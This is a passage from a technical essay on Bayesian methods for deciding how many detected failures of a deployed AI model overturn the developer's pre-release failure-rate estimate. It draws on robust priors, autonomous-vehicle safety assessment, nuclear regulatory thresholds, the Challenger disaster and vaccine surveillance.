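The obvious way to choose w, the probability that a pre-release estimate is sound, is to look at how often such estimates have turned out to be sound. Three of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by a factor of 3 or more, and one of those by a factor of more than 8. This suggests a w of 0.85 if all three count as failures, or 0.95 if only the largest error does. After 8 detections, the developer's prior has a weight of 0.11 with the first value and 0.29 with the second, and the posterior mean is 7.6 or 6.7 per million. The record is small, but in this example the uncertainty about w does not change the conclusion much.

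A developer can also start with a conclusion and calculate the prior weight needed to reach it. Weru and colleagues recommend considering this kind of tipping-point analysis. One earlier trial used it to find the smallest weight on adult data at which the analysis would show a benefit in adolescents. Here, the estimate remains more likely than not after 8 detections only if w was at least 0.98. Anyone who still defends the estimate on these assumptions needs to explain why it deserved that much confidence before release.

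Ratta and colleagues would instead ask the experts what result would leave them evenly divided over whether the earlier data are relevant. The answer determines the weight, w. With gamma(0.5, 0.05) as the robust component, an answer of 4 detections gives a w of 0.64, and an answer of 8 gives 0.98. Engineers may find it easier to name a count than a probability, and the method automatically accounts for how vague the robust component is. The resulting weight should still be checked against past errors, since a developer who is fond of an estimate will tend to name a high count.

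For a single failure rate, putting a probability distribution on w gives the same result as fixing w at its mean. Weru and colleagues cite a proof of this by Neuenschwander and colleagues. It holds because w enters the prior linearly, so averaging over w leaves only its mean. The distribution would matter for 20 kinds of failure that share one unknown w, because a few bad forecasts would then lower confidence in the rest.

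### Setting the weight from the count

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2022), in *Avoiding prior–data conflict in regression models via mixture priors*, reject weights of this kind because they correct one subjective choice with another. They propose an automatic rule that starts with all the weight on the informative prior and runs the prior predictive check. If the check finds a conflict, the rule moves just enough weight to the diffuse component for the mixture to pass.

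Applied to the running example with a threshold of 0.05, the rule gives the robust component no weight at all for 3 or fewer detections, since gamma(2, 2) passes by itself. For 8 detections, the upper-tail probability is 0.001 under gamma(2, 2) and 0.384 under the robust component. The robust weight 1 − w has to satisfy

w × 0.001 + (1 − w) × 0.384 = 0.05

which gives 1 − w = 0.13, or w = 0.87. Updating this mixture with the same 8 detections lowers the developer's weight to 0.13, close to the 0.16 from a fixed w of 0.9. The larger difference is at 4 detections, where the rule sets w at 0.99 and the updated weight is 0.98, compared with 0.83 under the fixed weight. The rule is therefore kinder to the estimate when the conflict is mild.

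The objection is that this uses the count twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. Egidi and colleagues acknowledge possible double use as a drawback in models with several unknowns, where their method plugs in estimates from the same data, but they don't regard a data-dependent prior as a major concern in general. They place their approach in what Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig call falsificationist Bayesian philosophy, which treats the prior as part of the model and therefore open to refutation. In extreme cases they recentre the informative prior on the data. They did this for an experiment in which 20 animals received a toxin, after the ordinary mixture still gave poor predictions.

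That is a reasonable defence if the aim is a stable estimate, as it is for them in regression. It works less well for judging a developer's claim. A weight set from the count is not a probability that anyone gave the estimate before release, so the updated weight can't be read as the probability that the estimate was sound. With 3 detections, the rule would set the weight as if the developer had never doubted the estimate.

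The rule doesn't remove the subjective choice either, because someone has to pick the threshold. Egidi and colleagues use 0.25 in one example and 0.05 in others. For 8 detections, a threshold of 0.25 would set w at 0.35 instead of 0.87. If a developer fixes w and the robust component before release, it cannot adjust them to suit the count, and outsiders can repeat the update.

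## Testing the conclusion against a whole set of priors

A developer who uses a mixture prior has to specify the full distribution of the robust component, but there is little evidence for choosing gamma(0.5, 0.05) over similar distributions.

Robust Bayesian analysis uses a set of priors instead of a single one. The analyst states only what is known about the prior, updates every prior that fits, and reports the lowest and highest answers. In *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, Lavine (1987) quotes James Berger's summary of this position, which is that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give approximately the same one.

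### Letting a tenth of the prior be anything

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study priors that are mostly the one an expert stated, plus a small "contamination". With a contamination of 10%, the developer's class of priors is

prior(λ) = 0.9 × dev(λ) + 0.1 × q(λ)

This looks like the mixture prior with w = 0.9, except that q can be any distribution. The developer wants to know the posterior probability that the rate is above the release limit of 3 per million.

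To make that probability as high as possible, put all of q on the rate above 3 that makes 8 detections most likely, which is exactly 8 per million. To make it as low as possible, put all of q on the rate within the limit that makes 8 detections most likely, which is exactly 3. The likelihood of 8 detections is 0.140 at a rate of 8 and 0.0081 at a rate of 3. The developer's own prior gave the count a probability of 0.00061, and its posterior puts 59% above the limit. So

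highest = (0.9 × 0.00061 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.140) / (0.9 × 0.00061 + 0.1 × 0.140) = 0.98

lowest = (0.9 × 0.00061 × 0.59) / (0.9 × 0.00061 + 0.1 × 0.0081) = 0.24

The mixture with gamma(0.5, 0.05) gives 0.93, near the top of this range. The same calculation for smaller counts gives much narrower ranges.

| Detected count | Probability of a rate above 3, gamma(2, 2) alone | Lowest over the class | Highest over the class |
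|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 1.7% | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 12% | 7% | 51% |
| 8 | 59% | 24% | 98% |

One detection roughly halves the width of the range, but eight widen it from 10 percentage points to about 75. Statisticians call this widening dilation, which *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) defines as a posterior range larger than the prior range over the same class.

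Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, explain why conflict has this effect. They use Peter Huber's 1973 general formulas for the two ends of the range. In these formulas, q matters only through the likelihood of the data at the rate q favours, divided by the probability that the original prior gave the data. In the running example, this ratio is at most 1.2 after 1 detection but can reach 229 after 8. When the prior and the data conflict, the denominator is small, so even a small contamination can dominate the posterior.

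They illustrate this with a Beta(5, 20) prior for a success probability. The largest possible ratio was 1.4 when 3 of 20 trials succeeded, which fits the prior, and about 46,000 when 17 of 20 succeeded. They conclude that their inferences are effectively robust when the prior and data agree, but may not be when the two conflict.

Under the last section's mixture, the probability that the estimate was sound was 16%. Across this class of priors, it ranges from 4%, when all of q's mass is at 8 per million, to practically 100%, when all of it is at a rate such as 1,000 per million.

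### The worst prior that fits a partial claim

A contamination class still requires a complete prior for the other 90%. Many developers could not defend that much detail and might only be willing to claim, "We are 90% sure that the rate is below 1 per million."

Conservative Bayesian inference takes a partial claim like this and, among all the priors that fit it, finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system's safety. Researchers first developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where they expected no failures in testing. Autonomous vehicles do crash, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to cover observed failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account.

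Their theorem assumes that the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal, and is certain that it is no lower than a floor. For any limit higher than the goal, the theorem gives the lowest posterior confidence that the rate is within that limit.

The worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates. The proof first moves any probability lying between the goal and the limit to beyond the limit, since it would otherwise count in the system's favour. It then moves the favourable probability θ to the rate between the floor and the goal that makes the data least likely. The remaining 1 − θ goes to the rate at or beyond the limit that makes the data most likely. (The limit itself stands for rates just above it.) If L(λ) is the likelihood and these two rates are x₁ and x₃, the guaranteed confidence is

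θ L(x₁) / [θ L(x₁) + (1 − θ) L(x₃)]

In the running example, θ is 0.9, the goal is 1 per million and the limit is 3. If monitoring had caught no failures, the likelihood would be e^(−λ), so the worst prior would put 90% on a rate of 1 and 10% on a rate of 3. The guaranteed confidence would then be 98.5%, up from 90% before release.

Now suppose monitoring had caught 1 failure, exactly as the developer expected. The likelihood becomes λe^(−λ), which is zero at λ = 0. Being "90% sure that the rate is below 1" allows a prior to put the whole 90% at a rate of zero, which a single failure rules out. Only the 10% on rates of 1 or more then remains, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero.

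The floor fixes this. After 1 detection, the guaranteed confidence is 85% with a floor of 0.1 per million, 37% with a floor of 0.01 and 6% with a floor of 0.001. The developer therefore has to argue, oddly, that the model's failure rate cannot be below the floor. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues justify a floor by citing unavoidable hardware failures, such as a tyre bursting on a motorway. An AI developer might cite the lowest failure rate that any comparable model has achieved, if anyone has measured it.

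After 8 detections, no floor on the rate would be enough to support the claim. Even if the developer could show that the favourable 90% of the prior probability is at exactly 1 per million, the unfavourable 10% could be at 8 per million, which fits the count far better. The guaranteed confidence in the claim would then be 0.06%.

### How many miles a vehicle would need

Zhao and colleagues compare their method with a RAND Corporation study that used classical statistics to calculate how far autonomous vehicles must drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a manufacturer aims to be 100 times safer than those drivers and is 90% confident of having succeeded. The lowest rate they allow is one fatal event in 10^15 miles. The table gives the mileage needed for each claim, with the Bayesian figures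 calculated at 95% confidence.

| Claimed upper limit, per 100 million miles | Fatal events seen | Classical method | Bayesian, uniform prior | Conservative Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 275 million | 275 million | 69 million |
| 0.41 | 1 | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 0.87 | 43 | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

With no fatalities, the manufacturer's prior confidence reduces the required mileage to a quarter of RAND's figure. If that confidence were only 10%, the requirement would be 476 million miles, more than RAND's. Once fatalities occur, the conservative method requires far more driving than the others. The 43 fatalities are the number expected over RAND's 4.97 billion miles if the true rate equalled the claimed limit, so the classical figure, unlike the Bayesian ones, isn't an analysis of 43 observed deaths.

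The requirement is large mainly because of the floor. The worst case puts the manufacturer's favourable 90% at the floor of one fatality per 10^15 miles, and each observed fatality is strong evidence against a rate that low. Raising the floor a thousandfold would cut the last figure in the table from about 79 billion miles to about 45 billion. If a manufacturer had one fatality just after completing the 69 million miles in the first row, the same formula would require about 1.6 billion miles in total to restore the original claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also finds that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

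Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra mileage is in the interest of public safety, because ordinary priors can contain unnoticed optimistic assumptions. They also warn against using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another. With no detections in the running example, the prior that gives the highest *expected* failure rate puts 90% on a rate of 1 and 10% on a rate of about 2. A developer who used it to check the release limit of 3 would find a 100% probability that the model is within the limit, because both rates are below 3. The lowest probability under any prior in the set is 98.5%, and the gap can be much larger in other problems.

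### Sets of gamma priors

The other two approaches allow some very strange priors. A more conventional option keeps the gamma family but replaces each of its two parameters with a range. Walter and Augustin proposed such sets in 2009, for priors that keep their form when updated. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, explain how these sets work for success probabilities, and the algebra is the same for Poisson counts.

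Describe each gamma prior by its mean y and its strength b, so that gamma(2, 2) has y = 1 and b = 2. Suppose the developer can only say that the mean is between 0.5 and 2 per million, and that the testing was worth between 1 and 4 million conversations. Each prior in the set has the posterior mean

(by + K) / (b + dN)

After 1 detection, the posterior means range from 0.6 to 1.8 per million, slightly narrower than the range before release. After 8 detections, the lowest posterior mean comes from the strongest prior with the lowest mean, (4 × 0.5 + 8)/5 = 2, and the highest comes from the weakest prior with the highest mean, (1 × 2 + 8)/2 = 5. The width of this range is 3, twice the pre-release width of 1.5.

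This happens only if the strength varies. If the developer fixed b at 2 and let only the mean vary, the range of posterior means would be 1 per million wide whether monitoring caught 1 failure or 800. When b varies, the priors give the data different weights. This has little effect if the data match the prior means, but the effect grows as the data move away from them. In Walter and Coolen's formula, the width has one term that doesn't depend on the data and another proportional to the distance between the observed rate and the nearest prior mean.

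Engineers have used these sets where data are scarce. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) describes an example with two observations of component lifetimes. The set of posteriors was smaller than the set of priors when the observations matched expectations, but about the same size when they conflicted, so the conflicting data added no precision. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the same approach to robot reliability, partly because a widening interval can signal danger.

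A set of gamma priors is more useful for revealing a conflict than for resolving it. Each posterior mean still falls between its prior mean and the observed rate, so the range of 2 to 5 per million excludes the observed rate of 8. After 80 detections, the posterior means would range from about 16 to 41, while the observed rate would be 80. The developer should treat the wider range as a warning that the priors no longer give similar estimates, and should not assume that the true rate lies inside it.

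### Whether the ranges are too wide to act on

One objection is that a developer learns almost nothing from a range of 24% to 98%. The set of gamma priors is no more decisive, since the probability of exceeding the release limit ranges from 7% to 92% across it.

Part of the width comes from priors that nobody would hold. To get 24%, the developer has to believe that if the estimate is wrong, the rate is exactly 3 per million. Moving that 10% of the prior slightly above 3 raises the answer from 24% to 83%, because the same probability now counts as exceeding the limit. Berger's standard requires agreement only among *reasonable* priors, which excludes this one.

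Berger and Berliner therefore also consider contaminations with restricted shapes, and Sivaganesan and Berger (1989) work out the ranges for contaminations with a single peak in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*. Suppose the developer requires q to have a single peak at 0.5 per million, the same peak as gamma(2, 2). The lowest answer then comes from a q spread evenly between 0.5 and 3, and the highest from one spread between 0.5 and about 12. The range shrinks to between 46% and 97%. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from a rise in the lower end, so ruling out strange priors makes the release look harder to defend.

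The remaining width shows how much the conclusion depends on details that the developer has no evidence for. Reporting only 59% from gamma(2, 2), or only 93% from the mixture, would hide that dependence. A wide range can also be enough for a decision. Before release, no prior in the unrestricted class gave more than an 11.6% probability of exceeding the limit. After 8 detections, none gives less than 24%. If the developer's policy is to withdraw the model when that probability passes 20%, every prior in the class leads to withdrawal. If the threshold is 50%, the class doesn't determine the action, and the developer needs either more data or a better argument about what happens when estimates fail.

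More data could quickly settle whether the model was over the limit. After 80 detections in 100 million conversations, both ends of the contamination range would be above 99.9%. The conclusion about whether the original estimate had been sound would still depend on the prior.

This defence works less well for conservative Bayesian inference. After 8 detections, the claim "90% sure that the rate is below 1 per million" guarantees almost no confidence that the model is within the limit. But it is also compatible with complete confidence, since the other 10% could all lie between 1 and 3 per million. A regulator could reasonably use the lower figure to reject a safety case that rests on that claim alone, but the figure is not an estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. Zhao and colleagues argue that a disappointing result is still useful because it exposes the gap between the evidence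 and the claim. Here, the developer would have to explain how the other 10% of the prior was distributed, which the original claim left out.

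## How many detected failures overturn an estimate at a given detection rate

A developer deciding whether to keep a model in service needs to have fixed, before release, the number of detected failures that would overturn the estimate. With an estimate of 1 failure per million conversations, 10 million conversations and a detection rate of 0.1, that number is between 4 and 8, depending on what "overturn" means.

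Overturning an estimate could mean that the count is too surprising, with a predictive tail probability below 5% or 1%. It could mean that the failure rate is probably over the release limit, with more than half of the posterior above 3 per million. Or it could mean that the developer's component of the mixture prior has fallen from 90% of the weight to less than half.

### The count that meets each rule

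The surprise rule is the easiest to calculate. For a gamma prior with shape 2, such as the developer's gamma(2, 2), the predictive tail probability is

P(K ≥ k) = q^k (1 + kp), where p = b/(b + dN) and q = 1 − p

Suppose monitoring catches half of all failures. Then dN = 5, p = 2/7 and q = 5/7. The formula gives 5.9% for 13 or more detections and 4.5% for 14 or more, so 14 is the lowest count that meets the 5% rule. (For other shapes, the negative binomial function in a spreadsheet does the same job.)

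The table gives the lowest count that meets each rule after 10 million conversations. The mixture is the earlier one, with 90% of its weight on gamma(2, 2) and 10% on gamma(0.5, 0.05).

| Rule | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections expected at 1 per million | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Count too surprising, 5% cut-off | 26 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Count too surprising, 1% cut-off | 36 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
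| Rate probably above the release limit, gamma(2, 2) | 35 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Rate probably above the release limit, mixture | 34 | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| Developer's weight in the mixture below one half | 43 | 23 | 7 | 2 |

Only the effective exposure matters, so the first column also applies to 100 million conversations at a detection rate of 0.1.

In the running example, 8 detections meet every rule. Four are surprising at the 5% level, which meets only the weakest rule, and the probability that the rate is above the limit is 12% under gamma(2, 2) and 21% under the mixture. At 6 detections the answer depends on the prior. That probability is 62% under the mixture but 32% under gamma(2, 2), because the gamma prior keeps the estimate lower.

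With perfect monitoring, the rules are triggered in a different order. A count of 26 is surprising, but it suggests a rate of only 2.6 per million, and with a gamma(2, 2) prior there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is above 3 per million. The developer's estimate was poor, but the release was probably fine. With 36 to 42 detections, the count is surprising even at the 1% level and the rate is probably over the limit, yet the mixture still gives more weight to the developer's prior. The robust component covers rates from nearly zero to 50 per million, so it gives any particular count near 40 a probability of only about 0.5%. The developer's prior gives such a count a probability that isn't much lower, and it started with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour.

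Poor monitoring makes a bad model harder to catch, even though it lowers the number of detections required (last column). Two detections at d = 0.01 correspond to a rate of 20 per million, whereas 4 detections at d = 0.1 correspond to 4 per million. If the true rate were 8 per million, the developer would have a 96% chance of reaching the 5% threshold at a detection rate of 0.1, but only a 19% chance at 0.01.

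### How the nuclear regulator separates surprise from risk

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007) applies two of these rules to the US reactor fleet. It covers events that can start an accident, such as a plant losing its outside power supply. For each kind of event, the commission's analysts calculated a predictive distribution for the industry's yearly count and set a limit that the count should have at most a 5% chance of reaching.

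The analysts expected 0.1 losses of a vital direct-current supply a year and set the limit at 2, which matches the last column of the table above. For losses of main feedwater, they expected 8.9 and set the limit at 15. This is much stricter than the developer's 26 for an expected count of 10, because the analysts knew the rate far better from years of operating records than a developer does from a round of pre-release testing. A developer who knew the rate was exactly 1 per million would need only 16 detections at d = 1.

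The limit is higher when the rate is more uncertain. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) gives newer limits based on operating records through 2020. Its figures imply about 2.5 losses of offsite power a year, and its limit for them is 9. If the rate were known exactly, the same 5% rule would give a limit of 6.

The regulator investigates when a count exceeds its limit. It uses a separate calculation to judge whether the excess is dangerous, weighting each kind of event by how much it raises the risk of core damage. An expert panel set the threshold for that risk at an increase of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The 2007 report gives the example of four very small coolant leaks in a year, against a limit of 2. If all four occurred at pressurised-water reactors, they would raise those reactors' risk by less than a thousandth of the threshold. The regulator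 would investigate the leaks, then tell Congress that they were unusual but not significant for risk.

An AI developer could use the same division. Four detections would start an investigation, and the developer would use the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds the release limit to decide whether to keep the model in service. The investigation may well find an explanation other than a higher failure rate. In 2003, US nuclear plants had 12 losses of offsite power against a limit of 8, but a single grid failure caused eight of them.

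### When the detection rate is uncertain

The thresholds so far are for a known detection rate. Suppose the developer thinks monitoring is equally likely to catch 5% or 20% of failures. The predictive tail probability is then the average of the tail probabilities at the two rates.

| Detected count or more | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
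| 6 | 0.04% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 2.0% | 0.98% |

The 5% threshold rises from 4 to 6, and the 1% threshold from 6 to 8. Part of the rise occurs because the average detection rate is now 0.125, the mean of 0.05 and 0.2, instead of 0.1. A detection rate known to be 0.125 would give thresholds of 5 and 7. The rest of the rise comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, since a high count might just mean that monitoring is catching a larger share of failures.

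The effect on the other rules is larger. After 8 detections, the developer's prior would make a detection rate of 0.2 nearly 600 times as likely as 0.05. High failure rates are very improbable under the gamma(2, 2) prior, so the count raises the probability of better monitoring instead. The probability that the failure rate is over the release limit falls from 59% to 24%, and it takes 11 detections instead of 8 to exceed one half. In the mixture, the developer's component keeps 60% of its weight after 8 detections, compared with 16% when d was fixed at 0.1, and loses its majority only at 9.

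The arithmetic is valid, but it uses the disputed estimate as evidence about the monitoring. A developer relying on the result should measure the detection rate d independently.

Without such a measurement, the developer can at least test each claim at the plausible detection rate least favourable to it. For the claim that the count is surprising, this is the highest rate. At d = 0.2 the 5% and 1% thresholds are 7 and 10, so the developer in the running example, with 8 detections, could defend this claim at the 5% level whichever rate is right. For the claim that the release is still safe, the least favourable rate is the lowest. At d = 0.05, 8 detections give a 78% probability that the failure rate is over the limit, even under gamma(2, 2), so the developer could not defend this claim.

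### When one detected failure is enough

The probability of at least one detection is never higher than the expected number of detections. So a single detection is surprising at the 5% level if the developer expected fewer than 0.05 detections, and at the 1% level if they expected fewer than 0.01.

In the running example, the expected number of detected failures reaches 0.01 after 100,000 conversations and 0.05 after 500,000. Under the developer's prior, monitoring would therefore have a 1-in-100 chance of catching a failure in the first 100,000 conversations. If it did catch one, the posterior mean under gamma(2, 2) would rise only to 1.5 per million, and the developer's weight in the mixture would fall from 90% to 54%. One early failure is a good reason to investigate, but under these priors it doesn't prove that the rate is dangerous.

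A single detected failure can be close to proof that the estimate is wrong if the estimate was extremely low and a plausible alternative is far higher. When a failure is unlikely under both rates, observing one multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by roughly the ratio of the two. The odds increase by a factor of about ten for an alternative ten times higher than the estimate, and by nearly a thousand for one a thousand times higher.

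The Space Shuttle is the best-known case. *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission report on the accident, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and management gave the lowest.

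If the flights were independent and management was right, the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights was

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^25 ≈ 0.00025

If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the probability of at least one loss in 25 Shuttle flights was 1 − 0.99^25, or about 0.22. Nobody could miss the loss of a Shuttle, so the detection rate was 1 and the count was certain.

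Exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 790 times as probable at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight as at management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who had been 99% sure of management's figure, with the engineers' figure as the only alternative, should have been about 11% sure of it after the accident. To still think it more likely than not, they would have needed to start nearly 99.9% sure.

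The 24 successful flights before *Challenger*, by contrast, were weak evidence. Both figures made that record likely, and it favoured management's by only about 1.3 to 1. Feynman makes the same point about tests in general. If the probability of failure really were 1 in 100,000, it would take an enormous number of flights to show it, and until then the string of successes would also fit many other figures.

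Feynman collected these estimates after the accident, when hindsight may have influenced the engineers, but older evidence also supported them. The range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight, and a 40% chance of a loss within 25 flights.

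NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Having a crew on board is a reason to want a low failure rate, but it isn't evidence of one, so it could not justify the 99.9% confidence someone would have needed in management's figure beforehand to still believe it after the accident.

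Another possible defence is that engineers can find and repair the fault that caused a failure, so the old record no longer applies. Feynman handled this sensibly for the Shuttle's main engines. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half, so the repairs had clearly helped. Feynman still allowed for at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, and added that the known but unsolved problems would raise the figure. NASA management put the risk from the engines at 1 in 100,000.

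The Shuttle estimate may not be unusual. The nuclear industry uses *probabilistic safety analysis* to calculate the risk of an accident from the risks of its parts. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), almost all earlier statistical studies found that this method greatly underestimates the risk. Those studies covered few accidents, so the size of the error is uncertain, but they are still a reason to doubt that anyone should be 99.9% sure of a very low estimate before there is a long operating record.

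### Setting the cut-off by its costs

A cut-off of 5% or 1% takes no account of what happens if the developer is wrong. Suppose that withdrawing a model whose rate is within the limit would cost $2 million in lost business. Leaving a model in service when its rate is over the limit would do $18 million of harm before the next review. Let P be the posterior probability that the rate is over the limit. The expected cost of keeping the model is 18P, and the expected cost of withdrawing it unnecessarily is 2(1 − P). The developer should withdraw the model if the first is larger, which happens when

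P > 2 / (2 + 18) = 10%

| Detected count | Probability of a rate above 3, gamma(2, 2) | Expected cost of keeping the model | Expected cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | $1.0 million | $1.9 million |
| 4 | 11.6% | $2.1 million | $1.8 million |
| 6 | 32% | $5.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 8 | 59% | $10.6 million | $0.8 million |

The developer should withdraw the model at 4 detections under both the gamma(2, 2) prior and the mixture prior. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, which takes 8 detections to reach under gamma(2, 2) and 6 under the mixture. The 5% surprise threshold is also 4 detections, but this is a coincidence.

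A developer who withdraws the model only when the count is surprising at the conventional 1% level waits for 6 detections. Under gamma(2, 2), that is the best policy only if a missed problem is between about two and four times as bad as a needless withdrawal. That ratio may be reasonable if the failure is an invented citation, but it is hard to defend if the failure is useful help with a nerve agent.

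The weights given to the two errors also have to be consistent with the original decision to release. If missing a problem were 99 times as bad as withdrawing the model needlessly, the threshold would be 1%. But under the gamma(2, 2) prior, the probability of exceeding the limit was already 1.7% before release, so a developer using those weights should not have released the model.

Investigation usually costs much less than withdrawal, so it should start at a lower count. An investigation that costs $200,000 and would reliably reveal a rate over the limit is worth doing once the probability of such a rate passes about 1%. In the running example, 2 detections are enough to reach that probability, even though a count of 2 is unsurprising.

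### Checking the count repeatedly

The surprise thresholds in the table apply if the developer checks once, after 10 million conversations. If the developer instead checks after every million and recalculates the 5% threshold each time, the threshold is 2 detections for the first three checks, 3 for the next three and 4 for the last four. Under gamma(2, 2), the chance of at least one false alarm is then 8.0%, compared with 4.5% for a single check at the end.

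The simplest remedy is to keep one threshold for the whole period. If the developer acts as soon as they detect a fourth failure, the false-alarm rate stays at 4.5% however often they check, because the count can't go down. The drawback is that the developer would not act on 3 detections in the first million conversations, although under their prior the chance of that many so early is about 1 in 2,500.

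Vaccine regulators face the same choice, and *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) calculates thresholds for it. The method compares the number of adverse events so far with the number expected at the normal rate, and raises an alarm when the log of the likelihood ratio passes a critical value. This value keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period of continuous monitoring. Longer monitoring creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the critical value rises from 2.85 when investigators plan to stop at 1 expected event to 3.47 at 10 and 4.32 at 1,000.

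Their shortest design, with 1 expected event, fits the running example if the developer treats 1 per million as exact. It would raise an alarm at 1 detection within about the first 220,000 conversations, 2 within 1.9 million, 3 within 5 million, 4 within 9 million, or 5 within 10 million.

Kulldorff and Silva also tried raising no alarm on the first one or two events, however early they came, which allows a lower critical value later on. If the running example required at least 3 detections, the alarm would sound at 3 detections within about 8 million conversations, or 4 within 10 million. If the true rate were four times the estimate, this minimum would raise the chance of an alarm from 57% to 67%. If it were ten times the estimate, the chance would be about 99% with or without the minimum, but the minimum would delay the alarm from an average of 2.2 million conversations to 3.0 million.

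Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring a minimum of 3 to 6 events before raising an alarm, and lower minimums work best when the true risk is much higher than expected. They consider an alarm after a single event inappropriate for a product already on the market. They also stress that delay does more harm after release than in a trial, because most people using the product are outside the surveillance system. For a failure as serious as the loss of a Shuttle, the harm from waiting for two more losses would far outweigh the gain in statistical power.

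Repeated checks cause less trouble for a rule based on the posterior. After 8 detections in 10 million conversations, a gamma(2, 2) prior gives a 59% probability that the rate is over the release limit, whether the developer has checked once or every morning. The developer doesn't have to correct that probability for the number of checks, though it is only as reliable as the prior.

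## When the detector, the exposure or the counting is at fault

Eight detections contradict an estimate of 1 failure per million only if the developer's other assumptions hold. The prior, the detection rate, the exposure and the counting model (the assumption that detections follow a Poisson distribution) can't all be right, but the conflict alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Testing the counting model first

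Evans and Moshonov test the counting model before the prior. If the counting model is wrong, there is no point in asking whether the developer favoured the wrong rates. More data can overcome a bad prior, but not a bad counting model.

One suitable check is a chi-squared goodness-of-fit test, which Evans (2007) mentions in *Comment*. Here it compares each day's detections with the number expected from an even spread. Suppose that over ten equally busy days, four of the eight detections fell on one day, two on another, and one each on two more. If failures are independent, a spread at least this uneven occurs about 3% of the time, whatever the failure rate. This is mild evidence that some of the failures are connected.

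With only 8 detections, the check is weak. The developer could reject a steady rate at the 5% level only if all 8 fell in the same half of the ten days. If the failure rate doubled halfway through, that would happen about 4% of the time.

The check also can't reveal a wrong detection rate, d. Detections are spread just as evenly over the days whether monitoring catches 80% of failures or 10%. Evans disputes the claim that checks with an informative prior cannot separate a bad prior from a bad sampling model. Running the checks in order does separate them when the fault is clustering, but the claim is correct for a steady error in d, because d and λ affect the count only through their product.

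Evans also recommends choosing the checks before seeing the data instead of looking for defects afterwards. A developer who dislikes a conflict has an incentive to look for defects, but would probably not look if the count were 1 and matched the estimate. That count could still be misleading, because a model with 10 failures per million would also produce about 1 detection if monitoring caught only 1% of them.

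### The asymmetry of detection

Better detection than the developer assumed can raise the expected count by a factor of at most 1/d, because monitoring can't catch more than all the failures. In the running example, raising d from 0.1 to 1 raises the expected count from 1 to 10. Better detection could therefore explain 8 detections, but even with perfect monitoring, the gamma(2, 2) prior gives 80 or more a probability of about 7 in a million.

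Better detection can raise the count less when monitoring is already good. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) studies tuberculosis in Brazil, where the estimated detection rate was between 84% and 91% from 2012 to 2014. Going from 84% to perfect detection would raise the recorded cases by only 19%.

A surplus of failures is harder to explain if monitoring detects a smaller share of them than the developer assumed. If it catches 5% of failures instead of 10%, the rate estimated from the data alone doubles to 16 per million, which is even further from the pre-release estimate.

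By contrast, poor detection can always explain a count lower than the prior predicts. Under the gamma(2, 2) prior, the probability of detecting no failures in 10 million conversations is 0.03 if monitoring catches every failure, 0.44 if it catches 10% of them and 0.91 if it catches 1%. After a count of zero, the posterior mean is 0.17 failures per million conversations if monitoring is perfect, but 0.67 if it catches 10%.

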